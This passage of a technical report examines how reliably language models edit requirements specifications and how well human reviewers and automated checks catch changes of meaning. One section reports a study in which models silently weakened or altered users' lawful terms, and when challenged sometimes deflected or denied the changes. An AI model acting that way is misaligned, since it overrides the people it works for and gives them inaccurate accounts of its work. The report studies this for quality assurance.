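Background information helped even GPT-5.4 only a little. With instructions alone, its overall scores were 0.70 on the error-handling requirements and 0.64 on the communication requirements. Adding passages from the standard or the description of the system raised these to at most 0.74 and 0.67. GPT-5.4 did best when the researchers gave it eight examples of finished conversions, chosen for their similarity to each requirement. The examples helped far more with communication, where the score rose to 0.83, than with error handling, where it rose to 0.75. A company starting a conversion has no finished examples, so it would first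 have to convert a good sample by hand.

Longer requirements are not necessarily much harder for a model to convert. In Roßkothen and colleagues' study, specialists' ratings of a requirement's conversions correlated only weakly with its length (−0.14) and with the number of requirements that people had split it into (−0.18). A team that reviews only its long requirements would therefore miss many poor conversions of short ones.

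### What twenty edits do to a document

A specification may go through many edits before anyone approves it, and an error in one edit carries over into the next. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) measured how such errors accumulate. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional fields and uses real documents such as accounting ledgers, recipes and subtitle files.

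Checking thousands of edits by hand would have been too much work, so the researchers used edits that can be reversed. For example, a model splits a ledger into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it gets those files and an instruction to merge them back into one ledger in date order. A perfect model would return the original. If *s* is the original document and *ŝ* is the version after *k* edits, or *k*/2 round trips, the score is

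> RS@*k* = sim(*s*, *ŝ*)

Here "sim" measures similarity from 0 to 1, where 1 means the contents are the same. The researchers wrote a separate program for each field to calculate it, because general measures often missed small changes of meaning. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, which count for 40%, 40% and 20% of the score. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't lower the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers it sharply. A good measure for requirements would likewise have to accept a deadline or pressure limit restated in different units but penalize a changed value.

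Laban and colleagues tested 19 models, each over ten round trips. The table shows percentage scores for the three best models and for GPT-4o, which Mircea and colleagues used for their revisions.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 |

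After 20 edits, the three best models had lost or damaged an average of about 25% of the content, and the average for all 19 models was 50%. Python code was the main exception, with 17 models keeping at least 98% of it, the level at which Laban and colleagues consider a model ready to work unsupervised. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached that level in 11 of the 52 fields, and no other model did better.

The fields discussed in the paper's main text don't include requirements specifications, and it is hard to say which field is closest. A recipe is similar in some ways, since it is ordinary prose in which a single wrong quantity can spoil the result. The models did worse on recipes than on code, but they also did better on repetitive, highly structured documents. A specification written entirely in EARS sentences has both qualities, so the models might do better on it than on a loosely written one, which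 is the kind that most needs editing.

In an analysis of GPT 5.2's results, splitting, merging and categorizing content caused much more damage than local changes to the text. This fits Okamoto and Kusumoto's finding that restructuring loses information. It also suggests that the error rate for rewording single requirements will underestimate the error rate for reorganizing a document.

When the weaker models damaged content, they mostly deleted it, while the best models mostly kept it but made it incorrect. A better model will make fewer errors in a team's requirements, but a check for missing requirement numbers will catch a smaller share of them.

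Most of the damage happened suddenly, not through the steady decline that the average scores suggest. A model would return the document almost unchanged for several round trips, and then its score would drop by 10 points or more in one. These drops accounted for about 80% of all the damage. With GPT 5.4, 14% of the test runs had one in the first round trip, and 55% had at least one by the tenth. An engineer who finds no errors in the first few results therefore learns little about the later ones.

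Four GPT models did worse when Laban and colleagues gave them tools to read and write files and run code, which let a model change one line without reproducing the whole document. After 20 edits, the models scored 6 points lower on average than they did without the tools, though GPT 5.4 scored only 3 points lower. The models often rewrote whole files anyway. The researchers used basic tools and say that a better system might do better, so this result is weak evidence about polished commercial editing agents.

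Scores were lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and 59.9% on documents of 10,000. A specification with thousands of requirements is much longer than that. Editing it in small pieces should help, but then the model can't detect when a requirement in one section depends on a definition in another. Adding related documents that the task didn't need also lowered GPT 5.4's score, from 77.8% to 71.5%. Teams that upload every project document to give the model context may be making its edits worse.

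These figures probably overstate the losses in requirements editing today. Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* describes the benchmark as a stress test, and few teams will have a model restructure the same document 20 times without looking at it. The follow-up gives a loss of 19% to 34% for strong models, which matches the original results for the five best models, so it provides no new evidence about later ones. In the 16 months between GPT-4o and GPT 5.4, the score after 20 edits rose from 14.7% to 71.5%. Newer models would very likely score higher still.

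### Whether newer models follow the user's terms

A more capable model can also change a text because its answer reflects a different judgment about what the text should say. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) tested 15 models, including several of the newest, on 145 business writing tasks, such as drafting negotiated payment terms or a personnel policy. The instructions were clear and lawful. A model could follow them or list suggested changes separately, and AlShikh counted how often it weakened or altered the user's terms without flagging the change.

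Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 62 of the 145 tasks (42.8%) and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 (29.7%). The other 13 models did so in 5.8% of tasks on average, although the rate was 13.8% for Gemini 4 Neon and 12.4% for GPT-6.2 Sol. The rates for the two Claude models are understated because they include tasks that produced no complete result. Without those tasks, the rates are 46.3% and 35.8%.

The models were writing new documents from instructions, so these are not error rates for edits. A model may well soften a harsh payment term, but it is less likely to soften a valve's deadline. Some requirements do look unwise to an outsider, though. The cabin-pressure requirement has an exception for manual mode that leaves a valve open while the cabin loses air. A model could easily treat that exception as a mistake and remove it, even though the crew may need it.

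Legal documents are probably the closest to requirements, because in both a single word can determine what someone must do. Of the four areas with the widest gaps between models, legal work had the highest rates of silent change, at 70.8% of tasks for the two Claude models and 19.9% for the others. A team that switches to a newer model therefore shouldn't assume the new model will change fewer requirements, even if it makes fewer mistakes elsewhere.

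Asking the model about its changes helps, but not reliably. AlShikh challenged Claude over 65 of the silent changes in four-turn conversations. Claude acknowledged substituting its own judgment in 75.4% of these cases. In 20%, it deflected the question, denied the change or kept the caveats it had added.

### How small error rates add up

The chance of at least one error in a specification rises with the number of requirements edited. If each edit has a probability *p* of being wrong and the errors are independent, the probability that all *n* edits are correct is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 8%, the probability that 20 edits are all correct is 0.92²⁰, or about 0.19, so a batch of that size would contain at least one error about four times out of five.

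| Share of edits that are wrong | Chance that 20 edits are all sound | Chance that 100 edits are all sound | Wrong edits expected in 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 19% | 0.02% | 240 |
| 1% | 82% | 37% | 30 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 90% | 3 |

A team would need an error rate of about 0.26% per edit to have a 95% chance that 20 edits are all sound. That is about one-thirtieth of Feneberger and Plösch's figure.

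Errors are unlikely to be independent. Abdulhai and colleagues found that when three different models revised students' essays, they all shifted the content in a similar direction, even when told to make only minimal edits. The students' own revisions varied in direction. If a model also changes requirements in a consistent way, such as by softening strict demands, it may make the same mistake throughout one specification and hardly ever in another.

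Differences in error rate between specifications change the chance of a flawless document but not the expected number of errors. Suppose a model gets 16% of edits wrong in half of all specifications and none wrong in the other half. The average error rate is still 8%, or 1.6 errors per 20 edits. But the chance that all 20 edits are correct rises from 19% to 52%, because half the specifications have no errors. The other half have twice the average number. A team using such a model should check a small sample from each specification before deciding how closely to read the rest, since a good result on the last project is weak evidence about the next.

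When GPT 5.4 edited the same text repeatedly in DELEGATE-52, damage accumulated more slowly than the first round trip would suggest, perhaps because the most fragile content went first. If the model had lost the same share of the remaining content in every round trip as in the first, its score after ten would have been 0.943¹⁰, or about 56%. The actual score was 71.5%. It still fell below 60% when Laban and colleagues continued to 100 edits.

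An engineer can limit this accumulation by comparing every new version with the last approved text. If the engineer compares it only with the previous draft, a deadline that changed in the third edit will look like part of the original when the fourth is reviewed.

### Why the measured rates cannot be averaged

The measured rate also depends on who decides whether the meaning has changed. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), researchers told models to reword claims as if polishing academic text while preserving the meaning. Annotators judged 81.8% of the rewrites consistent with the originals, but they often disagreed about which ones were faulty. Their agreement was 0.25 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

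When agreement is that low, the error rate depends heavily on how objections are counted. Suppose two people each consider 18% of the rewrites faulty and agree to that extent. The error rate would be about 7% if both must object and about 29% if one objection is enough. Requirements are more precise than most academic prose, so engineers may agree more often, but a single percentage from one group of judges can still leave out this kind of disagreement.

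The table shows the main results side by side. It omits studies in which the researcher plants errors to test whether a check detects them, such as *Same Change, Different Meaning* (Kaliutau, 2026), because they measure detection rather than how often errors occur.

| Study | Model | Task | Unit counted | Judge | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feneberger and Plösch | Not named in the abstract | Repairing 75 requirements, with questions to the engineer | Suggestions | The researchers | 8% changed the meaning |
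| Mircea and colleagues | GPT-4o | Clarifying user stories | 130 revisions | The people who wrote the originals | 5% introduced an error |
| Okamoto and Kusumoto, as reported by Roßkothen and colleagues | A 2025 model | Restructuring whole specifications | Requirements checked | People, by hand | 20% not retained |
| Darif and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | Converting avionics requirements to a template | Slots in correctly chosen patterns | A strict script | 22% and 33% did not match |
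| Roßkothen and colleagues | Qwen3 | Converting requirements to MASTeR | 103 ratings | Five specialists | 11% no help |
| Laban and colleagues | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT 5.4 | Reversible edits in 52 fields | Content of the document | A program for each field | 5% lost or damaged after 2 edits, 25% after 20 |
| *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* | Language models | Rewording claims | Rewritten claims | Annotators | 18% not consistent |
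| AlShikh | 15 models | Drafting business documents | 145 tasks per model | AlShikh's evaluation | 6% on average for 13 models, 30% and 43% for the other two |

Averaging the last column would be meaningless, partly because the studies count different units. For example, if a specification has 100 requirements with five slots each, and a model gets one slot wrong in 20 of the requirements, the error rate is 4% when counted by slot and 20% when counted by requirement.

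The studies also count different faults. The specialists who rated the MASTeR conversions judged usefulness, not faithfulness, and a slot that doesn't match the human version may just contain a synonym. Only Feneberger and Plösch directly counted changes of meaning in edited requirements. They also built the tool, and their figure is for a process in which an engineer answered the model's questions.

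A team that needs an error rate for its own project will have to measure it. It can take a random sample of edits, have people who know the intended meaning compare each edit with the original, and record every change that nobody asked for. The sample has to be fairly large. If the team checks 100 edits and finds no errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, or 90 wrong edits in a specification of 3,000 requirements.

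## How well human reviewers catch errors

The earlier cost calculations assumed that reviewers notice 60% of the wrong edits they read. In experiments on requirements documents, a person reading alone has usually done worse than that, although several people together can do better.

### Inspection before language models

*Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development* (Fagan, 1976) describes how teams at IBM inspected designs and code. A team of about four people first studies the material individually. At the meeting, one member explains it piece by piece in their own words while the others look for errors. A moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, notes each error. Nobody looks for solutions there, because Fagan thought a team works best with one objective at a time. The designer or programmer then corrects the errors, and the moderator checks that all are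 resolved.

Fagan limits a session to two hours, because most teams find fewer errors after that, and allows two sessions a day. At six minutes per edit, an engineer could then compare 40 edits a day. A specification with 3,000 edits would take 75 working days, or 15 weeks, twice the seven and a half weeks calculated earlier. Fagan also tells the team to inspect everything again if the author has reworked more than 5% of the material, a limit that a model far exceeds when it rephrases every requirement.

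At the insurer Aetna, inspections found 82% of the errors in a program of about 4,400 statements. Later testing found the rest, and no more appeared in acceptance testing or six months of use. This figure leaves out any errors that everybody missed, as does the Bosch reviewers' similar record. Researchers can get a stricter measure by giving reviewers a document with known faults.

Porter and Votta tested inspection methods in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections* with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, after an earlier run with 48 graduate students. Teams of three inspected specifications for a car's cruise control, which had 26 known faults, and a water-level monitor, which had 42. People had introduced these faults by accident while writing or adapting the documents. Some teams read without any particular method, others used a checklist based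 on several industrial ones, and in the rest, each member followed a detailed procedure for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions or inconsistent data types.

Basili, Green and colleagues (*The Empirical Investigation of Perspective-Based Reading*) tried a related method with developers at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, in which one reader writes tests for the requirements, another sketches a design and a third drafts a user manual. Each answers a set of questions while working. The tester, for instance, asks whether the test will give the right value in the right units, and whether a developer could read the requirement differently.

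This method might have caught the edit that turned the cabin valve's 2-second deadline into a waiting time. Someone writing a test for the new sentence would have to decide when to start timing, and would probably notice that the sentence no longer limits how long the valve may take to close.

The table gives the average share of known faults that people found. The NASA figures come from the second run of the experiment, in 1995. Basili and colleagues calculated the team results by combining the faults that three separate readers had found.

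| Readers | Documents | Usual reading | Specific procedure or perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| One NASA developer | Cash machine, parking garage | 25% | 32% |
| One NASA developer | Flight software | 47% | 51% |
| Three NASA developers | Cash machine, parking garage | 48% | 62% |
| Three NASA developers | Flight software | 79% | 85% |
| Three Lucent developers | Cruise control, water level | 21% | 38% |
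| Three graduate students | Cruise control, water level | 35% | 51% |

A specific task helped reviewers in every row of the table, although the difference for one developer reading flight software could easily be chance. In the NASA study, everyone used their usual method on the first day and the new one two days later, so practice could explain part of the improvement.

If reviewers catch 25% of errors instead of 60%, reading every edit saves money only when a missed error costs more than $500, up from $208. Full review is still worthwhile at Bosch's repair costs. A lower catch rate also reduces the benefit of reading every edit instead of only the flagged ones. In the hypothetical batch with 80 wrong edits, reading all 1,000 at a 25% catch rate would leave 60 errors, and reading only the 164 flagged edits would leave 62.

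These experiments probably underestimate how well an engineer could check an AI edit, because the readers had no correct version to compare with the faulty one. But the readers also had far more errors to find. The parking-garage document had 27 planted defects in 16 pages, whereas at an error rate of 8%, only about one AI edit in twelve is wrong. Reviewers who rarely find an error may stop looking carefully.

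### Replacing student reviewers with GPT-4-Turbo

A team short of reviewers might use a second model to inspect the first one's edits. In *Can Large Language Models (LLMs) Compete with Human Requirements Reviewers?*, Seifert, Jöckel and colleagues (2025) repeated an experiment with GPT-4-Turbo in place of the computer science students who had searched requirements documents for defects. They tried prompts based on unguided, checklist and perspective-based reading, first on a practice document and then on two others.

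GPT-4-Turbo listed only a few defects, although it had room for a much longer answer. These rarely matched the sample solution. They also varied little between prompts, which suggests that asking the same model to read as a tester and then as a designer adds less than asking two people to take those roles.

The comparison with students is approximate. The researchers had to adapt the instructions and materials for a model, and they used a single prompt because the students had received everything at once. A model that could ask questions or reread the document in stages might have done better. A reported defect that isn't in the sample solution may still be real. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4-Turbo, so these results are weak evidence about what a model could find today.

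### Inspecting requirements with ChatGPT's help

Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, tested whether ChatGPT helps people inspect requirements. Their participants were 34 undergraduate computer engineering students at the University of Florence. After a lesson on inspection and prompting, each student inspected one specification with ChatGPT and one without, a week apart. Half used ChatGPT in the first session and half in the second. This crossover design lets researchers compare each student's performance with and without ChatGPT.

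The specifications described two video games. Arkanoid had 40 requirements, 21 of them with a requirements smell, and Snake had 39, with 19 smells. The researchers had added some of the smells so that the documents covered nine types, including vague pronouns, weak verbs and contradictory numbers. The students marked each smell they found and judged whether it was likely to cause a misunderstanding.

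Broccia and colleagues scored detection with the F1 measure, which combines the share of smells a student found with the share of the student's reported smells that were real. Scores were about 8% lower with ChatGPT, but the 95% credible intervals (the range of plausible averages for each condition) overlapped, so the true difference could be smaller or absent. ChatGPT did not save significant time or affect how well students judged the severity of the smells they found.

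The researchers suggest that the students left part of the work to ChatGPT and read less carefully. That is plausible, but the experiment did not measure how carefully anyone read. ChatGPT may also have given advice that even a careful novice could not recognise as bad.

Broccia and colleagues found that students did better in the second session. Those who had started without ChatGPT improved by about 12%, compared with 6% or 7% for those who had started with it. The researchers conclude that using the tool too early may slow learning, and they recommend teaching inspection by hand first.

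This conclusion about learning is less certain than it looks. Everyone inspected Arkanoid first and Snake second, so part of the general improvement could be because Snake was easier. The two groups and two sessions also provide only four average scores, which are too few to determine the five quantities the analysis has to estimate: the overall level, the effect of ChatGPT, the effect of practice, any difference between the groups and any difference in how much they learned. The estimates for ChatGPT and for learning therefore depend partly on other assumptions in the statistical model.

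The experiment also differs from reviewing AI edits. The students inspected specifications the researchers supplied and had no earlier version to compare them with. They looked for smells, but an edit can remove a smell and also change the meaning. If the cabin-pressure requirement loses "unless manual mode is active", the remaining sentence has no obvious smell. The models were from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, as available in May 2025, and experienced engineers might have used them differently.

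Broccia and colleagues call the effect of language model assistance on inspection "largely unexplored". Neither they nor the earlier inspection researchers had engineers check a model's edits for known changes of meaning. The practitioners who tried ImReq did review AI edits, but nobody counted the errors they missed.

### Why people accept wrong suggestions

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias can lead people to discount even information that contradicts a machine's output. An engineer with this bias might approve a rewrite that omits the manual-mode exception even though the original, which includes it, is on the same screen. According to the report, the strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

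*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,784 participants recruited online. Each person saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Each table appeared below a value for a particular year and type of emission, "according to the AI". Participants decided whether the value was correct, using rules that stayed visible on the screen. The researchers had prepared the values by hand, so they knew which ones were wrong and why. They scored the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong value.

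How many errors people caught depended heavily on the kind of error. The last column gives a similar error in the cabin-pressure requirement.

| What was wrong with the value | Share caught | Similar error in a requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Its digits | 82% | 70 kPa becomes 10 kPa |
| It came from the wrong year or type of emission | About 77% | The 2-second deadline becomes a 2-second wait |
| It broke the rules for what counts | 31% | A new condition looks sensible but defeats the requirement's purpose |

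Random guessing would have caught 50% of the errors in the last row. Participants caught fewer because the value was in the table and looked right. In another table, the value was correct, but only 21% accepted it because recognising this required knowledge of emissions accounting. Participants were therefore best at finding errors that a simple script can also find, and worst at finding those that required understanding.

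Beck and colleagues also required half the participants to supply the correct value whenever they rejected one. This group missed more errors but rejected fewer correct values, so its overall accuracy was no worse (68%, against 66% for the others). For an aircraft valve, accepting a wrong edit is the more serious mistake because it may leave the valve open, whereas rejecting a sound edit keeps the original wording.

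A bonus for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect, though it was only 75 pence. Whether the first three values were all right or all wrong also made no difference. This is mildly reassuring for engineers who see several good edits in a row, but three values are far fewer than the 200 edits an engineer might review in an afternoon.

Attitudes towards AI mattered more. Participants who viewed AI favourably in a survey a week earlier accepted more wrong values and were less accurate than the sceptics. Fewer than half of the participants took that survey, and it measured existing attitudes, so the difference could have other causes.

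The experiment cannot measure the AI label's effect, because every participant saw suggestions and was told they came from an AI. People might have accepted the same wrong values from a colleague. The participants were also paid online workers with no stake in the emissions data. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) covers nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In all four studies without it, experts did tasks suited to their field. The other studies that combined experts with realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of bias. An engineer checking requirements for their own project may therefore be more careful than Beck and colleagues' participants.

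Experts can also be misled by AI suggestions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. In 560 assessments, the advice led them to move their estimate across a 25% threshold 67 times. They corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases and abandoned a correct judgment in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not make switches from right to wrong more common, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

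### Developers who start from an AI's code review

Programmers have more experience than requirements engineers of reviewing text with a model's help. In a code review, a developer reads a colleague's change to a program before it is added to the product. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) describes a controlled experiment in which 29 developers reviewed programs containing planted issues. Some worked unaided, while others started from a review written by ChatGPT Plus and could delete, reword or add comments.

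In one experiment, developers given a ChatGPT review kept an average of 89% of the issues it raised. They reported more low-severity issues than developers who worked alone, but no more high-severity ones. In their summary of the experiment in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) add that the AI's review drew developers' attention to different places but didn't save time or make them more confident.

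The developers judged most of the issues valid and may have been right, so the high share they kept isn't necessarily a sign of automation bias. The effect on attention is more worrying for requirements. If a check highlights five vague words in a specification, an engineer may fix all five and overlook a missing exception that the check didn't flag.

AI reviewers have improved a great deal since that experiment. Yang and colleagues tested them on 1,000 changes to public software, each of which had introduced a bug that people later confirmed. Claude Opus 5 identified the bug within its first five comments in 71.9% of cases, up from 47.7% for Opus 4.6 about five months earlier. Reviews of that quality could well help developers find more severe bugs than ChatGPT's did in 2024. Performance was up to 25.5% lower on a large company's private code, partly because more of the bugs there could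 not be recognised from the changed lines alone.

Code review resembles the review of AI edits in some ways. In both, the reviewer compares an old version with a new one, must judge whether the change does what was intended, and may need to know about other parts of the system. A one-word change can cause a failure in either.

But a program has one exact meaning and a developer can run it to check it, while an engineer who is unsure about a requirement, such as the sentence about the outflow valve, has to ask someone. The roles were also different. In the experiment, people judged ChatGPT's criticism of programs, whereas an engineer who approves edits has to criticise the model's own work. The experiment is therefore better evidence about adding an AI check to a human review than about how many wrong edits the human would catch unaided.

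### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most common aid is a display of the differences between two versions, such as ImReq's highlighting. None of the experiments above compared reviewers with and without such a display, so the size of any benefit is unknown. Beck and colleagues' participants had the source table in front of them and still missed most of the errors that depended on the rules. An engineer who sees the phrase "for more than 500 milliseconds" highlighted still has to ask who requested it.

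A display can also mark too much. If an edit moves the manual-mode exception to the front of the sentence, the meaning stays the same, but the display could highlight half the sentence, while it would highlight only one word if "shall" became "should". The short script described earlier could list the changes it finds separately from changes in word order, so that reviewers don't overlook a small change among large ones.

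Another remedy is to have people judge an edit before they see the AI's verdict on it. The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* did this, and still changed more judgments from right to wrong than from wrong to right. We can't tell from their 7% figure whether judging first helped, because that would require a comparison with experts who saw the advice from the start. Recording the first judgment does let a team count how often the AI's verdict changed an engineer's mind and in which direction.

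Broccia and colleagues recommend a similar order for inspections, in which people look for defects themselves before using the model. Users may not like this order. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at the Swedish company WirelessCar tried one tool that showed an AI's code review at the start and another that gave help on request. They mostly preferred to see the review first, although this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. This finding is about preference, and developers could still miss more errors with the tool they prefer.

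A tool could also withhold its verdict when it is unsure, which researchers call selective prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), a study of clinicians, found that this reduced the harm from wrong advice but increased false negatives, where people miss something that is there. The equivalent error in reviewing AI edits is missing a change of meaning, so teams have reason to be cautious about this approach.

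Checklists are easy to use and popular, but the evidence for them is poor. In Porter and Votta's experiment, students with a checklist did no better than students without one. Teams of professionals did worse with a checklist, finding 17% of the faults in the water-level document compared with 24% without one, and 15% compared with 27% in the cruise-control document. Each average covers only two teams, so the checklist may not have done any harm, but it didn't help much.

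In Porter and Votta's experiment, teams whose readers each followed a specific procedure found more faults than teams that used a checklist, even though the procedures covered only about half of the faults on the checklist. To review AI edits this way, one engineer could list every condition and exception in the original requirements and look for each one in the edited version. Another could write a test from the original and try to use it on the edited version.

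Adding a second reviewer helps even without a special procedure. On the cash-machine and parking-garage documents, one NASA developer reading in the usual way found 25% of the defects on average, and three together found 48%. Three would have found 57% if they had missed defects independently, but they tended to overlook the same ones.

The two extra readers together caught 31% of the defects the first reader had missed. Because readers find the easier defects first, the second reader alone must have caught at least 17% of those missed defects. The earlier plan to have a second engineer read the flagged edits needed a catch rate of just over one in six, so these readers would have been barely good enough. The same calculation for the flight-software documents gives at least 37%, well above the rate the plan needed.

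The reviewers should combine their written findings rather than decide by discussion. When Porter and Votta's professional teams met, they found 5.0% of the total faults for the first time, but failed to record 6.7% that a member had already found. Members may have forgotten these faults or let colleagues talk them out of reporting them. If even one reviewer objects to an AI edit, the question should go to someone who knows what the customer wanted.

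Better working conditions may matter as much as any method. In the 1994 NASA pilot run, developers read 27-page flight documents at their own desks, with phone calls and other interruptions, and found about 14% of the defects. For the 1995 run, Basili and colleagues shortened the documents, added a training session on them and moved everyone to a classroom. The average rose to 47% with the same usual method. Because different people took part and the changes were made together, it is unclear which change helped, but all three are easy to copy.

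The evidence for choosing experienced reviewers is less consistent. In Mircea and colleagues' study, experienced participants reported most of the errors in GPT-4o's revisions. But in the NASA experiment, developers' years of experience in a role had little relation to how many defects they found when reading from that role's perspective.

A team can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors among the edits. In *(Over)Reliance on Test Agents in AI-Assisted Software Testing*, Enoiu (2026) similarly proposes measuring how often software testers who supervise AI agents accept incorrect claims and how often they overrule the agent. Enoiu has no results yet, but inspection researchers have long used planted errors to compare reading methods.

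Suppose a team plants 20 errors in a batch and its reviewers find 12 of them, along with 30 real ones. Their estimated catch rate is 60%, so the batch probably contained about 50 real errors, of which about 20 remain. With only 20 planted errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate is 36% to 81%, and the number of real errors remaining could be from about 7 to 53. With 100 planted errors and 60 found, the interval narrows to 50% to 70%.

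The estimate depends on which errors the team plants. Beck and colleagues' participants would have seemed excellent reviewers in a test with wrong digits and poor ones in a test of the rules, so a team should plant several kinds of error and count each kind separately. It also needs a list of the planted errors and a program that confirms they are all gone before anyone approves the baseline. Errors that the same model made on earlier projects are more realistic than invented ones, but the team knows only about those that somebody caught, which were probably easier to catch.

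## How well automated checks detect a change of meaning

The earlier cost calculations assumed an automated check that flags 90% of wrong edits and 10% of sound ones. The best checks have caught more than 90% of the errors that researchers planted in short requirements. They have caught a much smaller share when a model had also rewritten the surrounding text, or when the error was something left out.

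### Word overlap and sentence embeddings

The simplest check counts shared words, as ImReq's token similarity does. "The controller shall close the outflow valve" has six distinct words. Inserting "not" after "shall" turns the requirement into a prohibition, but six of the seven distinct words across both versions are still shared, so the score is 6/7, or 0.86. Replacing "close" with "shut" instead makes no difference to a developer, yet the score is lower, at 5/7, or 0.71.

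A reversal is even harder to detect with this score in a longer sentence. Adding one new word to a sentence with *n* distinct words gives a score of *n*/(*n* + 1), so adding the same "not" to the full cabin-pressure requirement gives 0.95. The table lists the scores for that requirement and the edits discussed earlier.

| Edit to the cabin-pressure requirement | Meaning | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|
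| "Not" inserted after "shall" | Reversed | 0.95 |
| "Shall" becomes "should" | Weakened | 0.91 |
| The deadline becomes a waiting time | Changed | 0.83 |
| A 500-millisecond condition appears | Changed | 0.81 |
| The exception moves to the front and the deadline is reworded | Same | 0.80 |
| The exception disappears | Changed | 0.76 |

No cut-off score separates the harmless edit from those that change the meaning. Flagging every score below 0.80 catches only the missing exception. To catch the inserted "not", a team would have to flag scores of 0.95 and below, which would include almost every rewording.

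Sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers behind ImReq's other score, deal with synonyms better. A program usually compares two lists, *a* and *b*, by their cosine similarity:

> cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of matching entries, and the bottom removes the effect of the lists' lengths as vectors. A score of 1 means the lists point in the same direction. "Close" and "shut" get similar numbers, so swapping them barely changes the score, but inserting "not" often barely changes it either.

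In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) tested whether embedding models score a sentence as more similar to its paraphrase than to its negation. People rated "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" as almost equivalent to "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", but eight of nine models gave the negated original a higher score than this paraphrase, and the ninth scored them equally. In a test of many more sentence pairs, even when people considered the pair nearly or completely equivalent, the models ranked the paraphrase above the negation only 77% of the time on average.

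*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports the same problem with a long sentence about research grants. Negating the sentence gave a higher similarity (0.98) than changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" (0.96).

Embeddings behave this way because they mostly represent a sentence's topic, which is useful for search. Cao improved the results by giving more weight to the entries that best separated negations from paraphrases in a set of examples, but detecting a changed pressure limit would presumably need a separate correction. General similarity measures also missed small changes in the documents that Laban and colleagues studied, and the scores Roßkothen and colleagues tried were less reliable for more complicated requirements. Low scores are still useful for flagging rewrites that have drifted a long way, but a high score is very weak evidence that the meaning is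 the same.

### Comparing requirements field by field

IDRAAK, which Ahir presented in August 2026 for checking translated requirements, breaks each requirement into named fields and compares them one by one. The fields include the actor, the action, the object, the strength of the obligation, whether the statement is positive or negative, every numerical limit with its unit, conditions, timing and exceptions. The table applies this idea to the edit that turned the cabin valve's deadline into a waiting time.

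| Field | Original | Edited |
|---|---|---|
| Actor, action, object | Controller, close, outflow valve | The same |
| Obligation | Mandatory | The same |
| Condition | Pressure falls below 70 kPa | Pressure stays below 70 kPa for 2 seconds |
| Deadline | Within 2 seconds | None |
| Exception | Manual mode is active | The same |

The fields show that the "2 seconds" has moved, which the short script described earlier would miss. Unlike a similarity score, they also show a reviewer what to look at. Since IDRAAK accounts for units, it should also accept "2,000 milliseconds" in place of "2 seconds".

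The comparison is reliable only if the program fills in the fields correctly. IDRAAK can fill them in using fixed text patterns, a language model (GPT-4o-mini) or both. Ahir compared these versions with a much simpler method, a single prompt that contains the two requirements and six worked examples and asks GPT-4o-mini whether the meaning has changed.

The test used 300 requirements generated from templates in ten engineering fields. A program produced 890 altered versions of them, 748 with a planted change of meaning and 142 harmless paraphrases. This imbalance makes accuracy and F1 scores misleading. A program that flagged every version would be right 84% of the time and have an F1 score of 0.913, even though it couldn't tell a change of meaning from a paraphrase.

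Ahir therefore relies mainly on the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which uses all four possible outcomes. If *TP* is the number of changes caught, *TN* the number of paraphrases approved, *FP* the number of false alarms and *FN* the number of changes missed, then

> MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*))

A perfect check scores 1, and a check no better than chance scores 0. A check that always gives the same answer also scores 0, by convention.

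| Method | F1 | MCC | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag everything | 0.913 | 0 | None |
| Fill the fields with text patterns and compare them | 0.898 | 0.474 | 0.1 seconds |
| Fill the fields with patterns and GPT-4o-mini and compare them | 0.918 | 0.501 | 181 minutes |
| Give GPT-4o-mini both texts and the differences between fields | 0.926 | 0.411 | 27 minutes |
| Give GPT-4o-mini both texts and six examples | 0.983 | 0.888 | 17 minutes |

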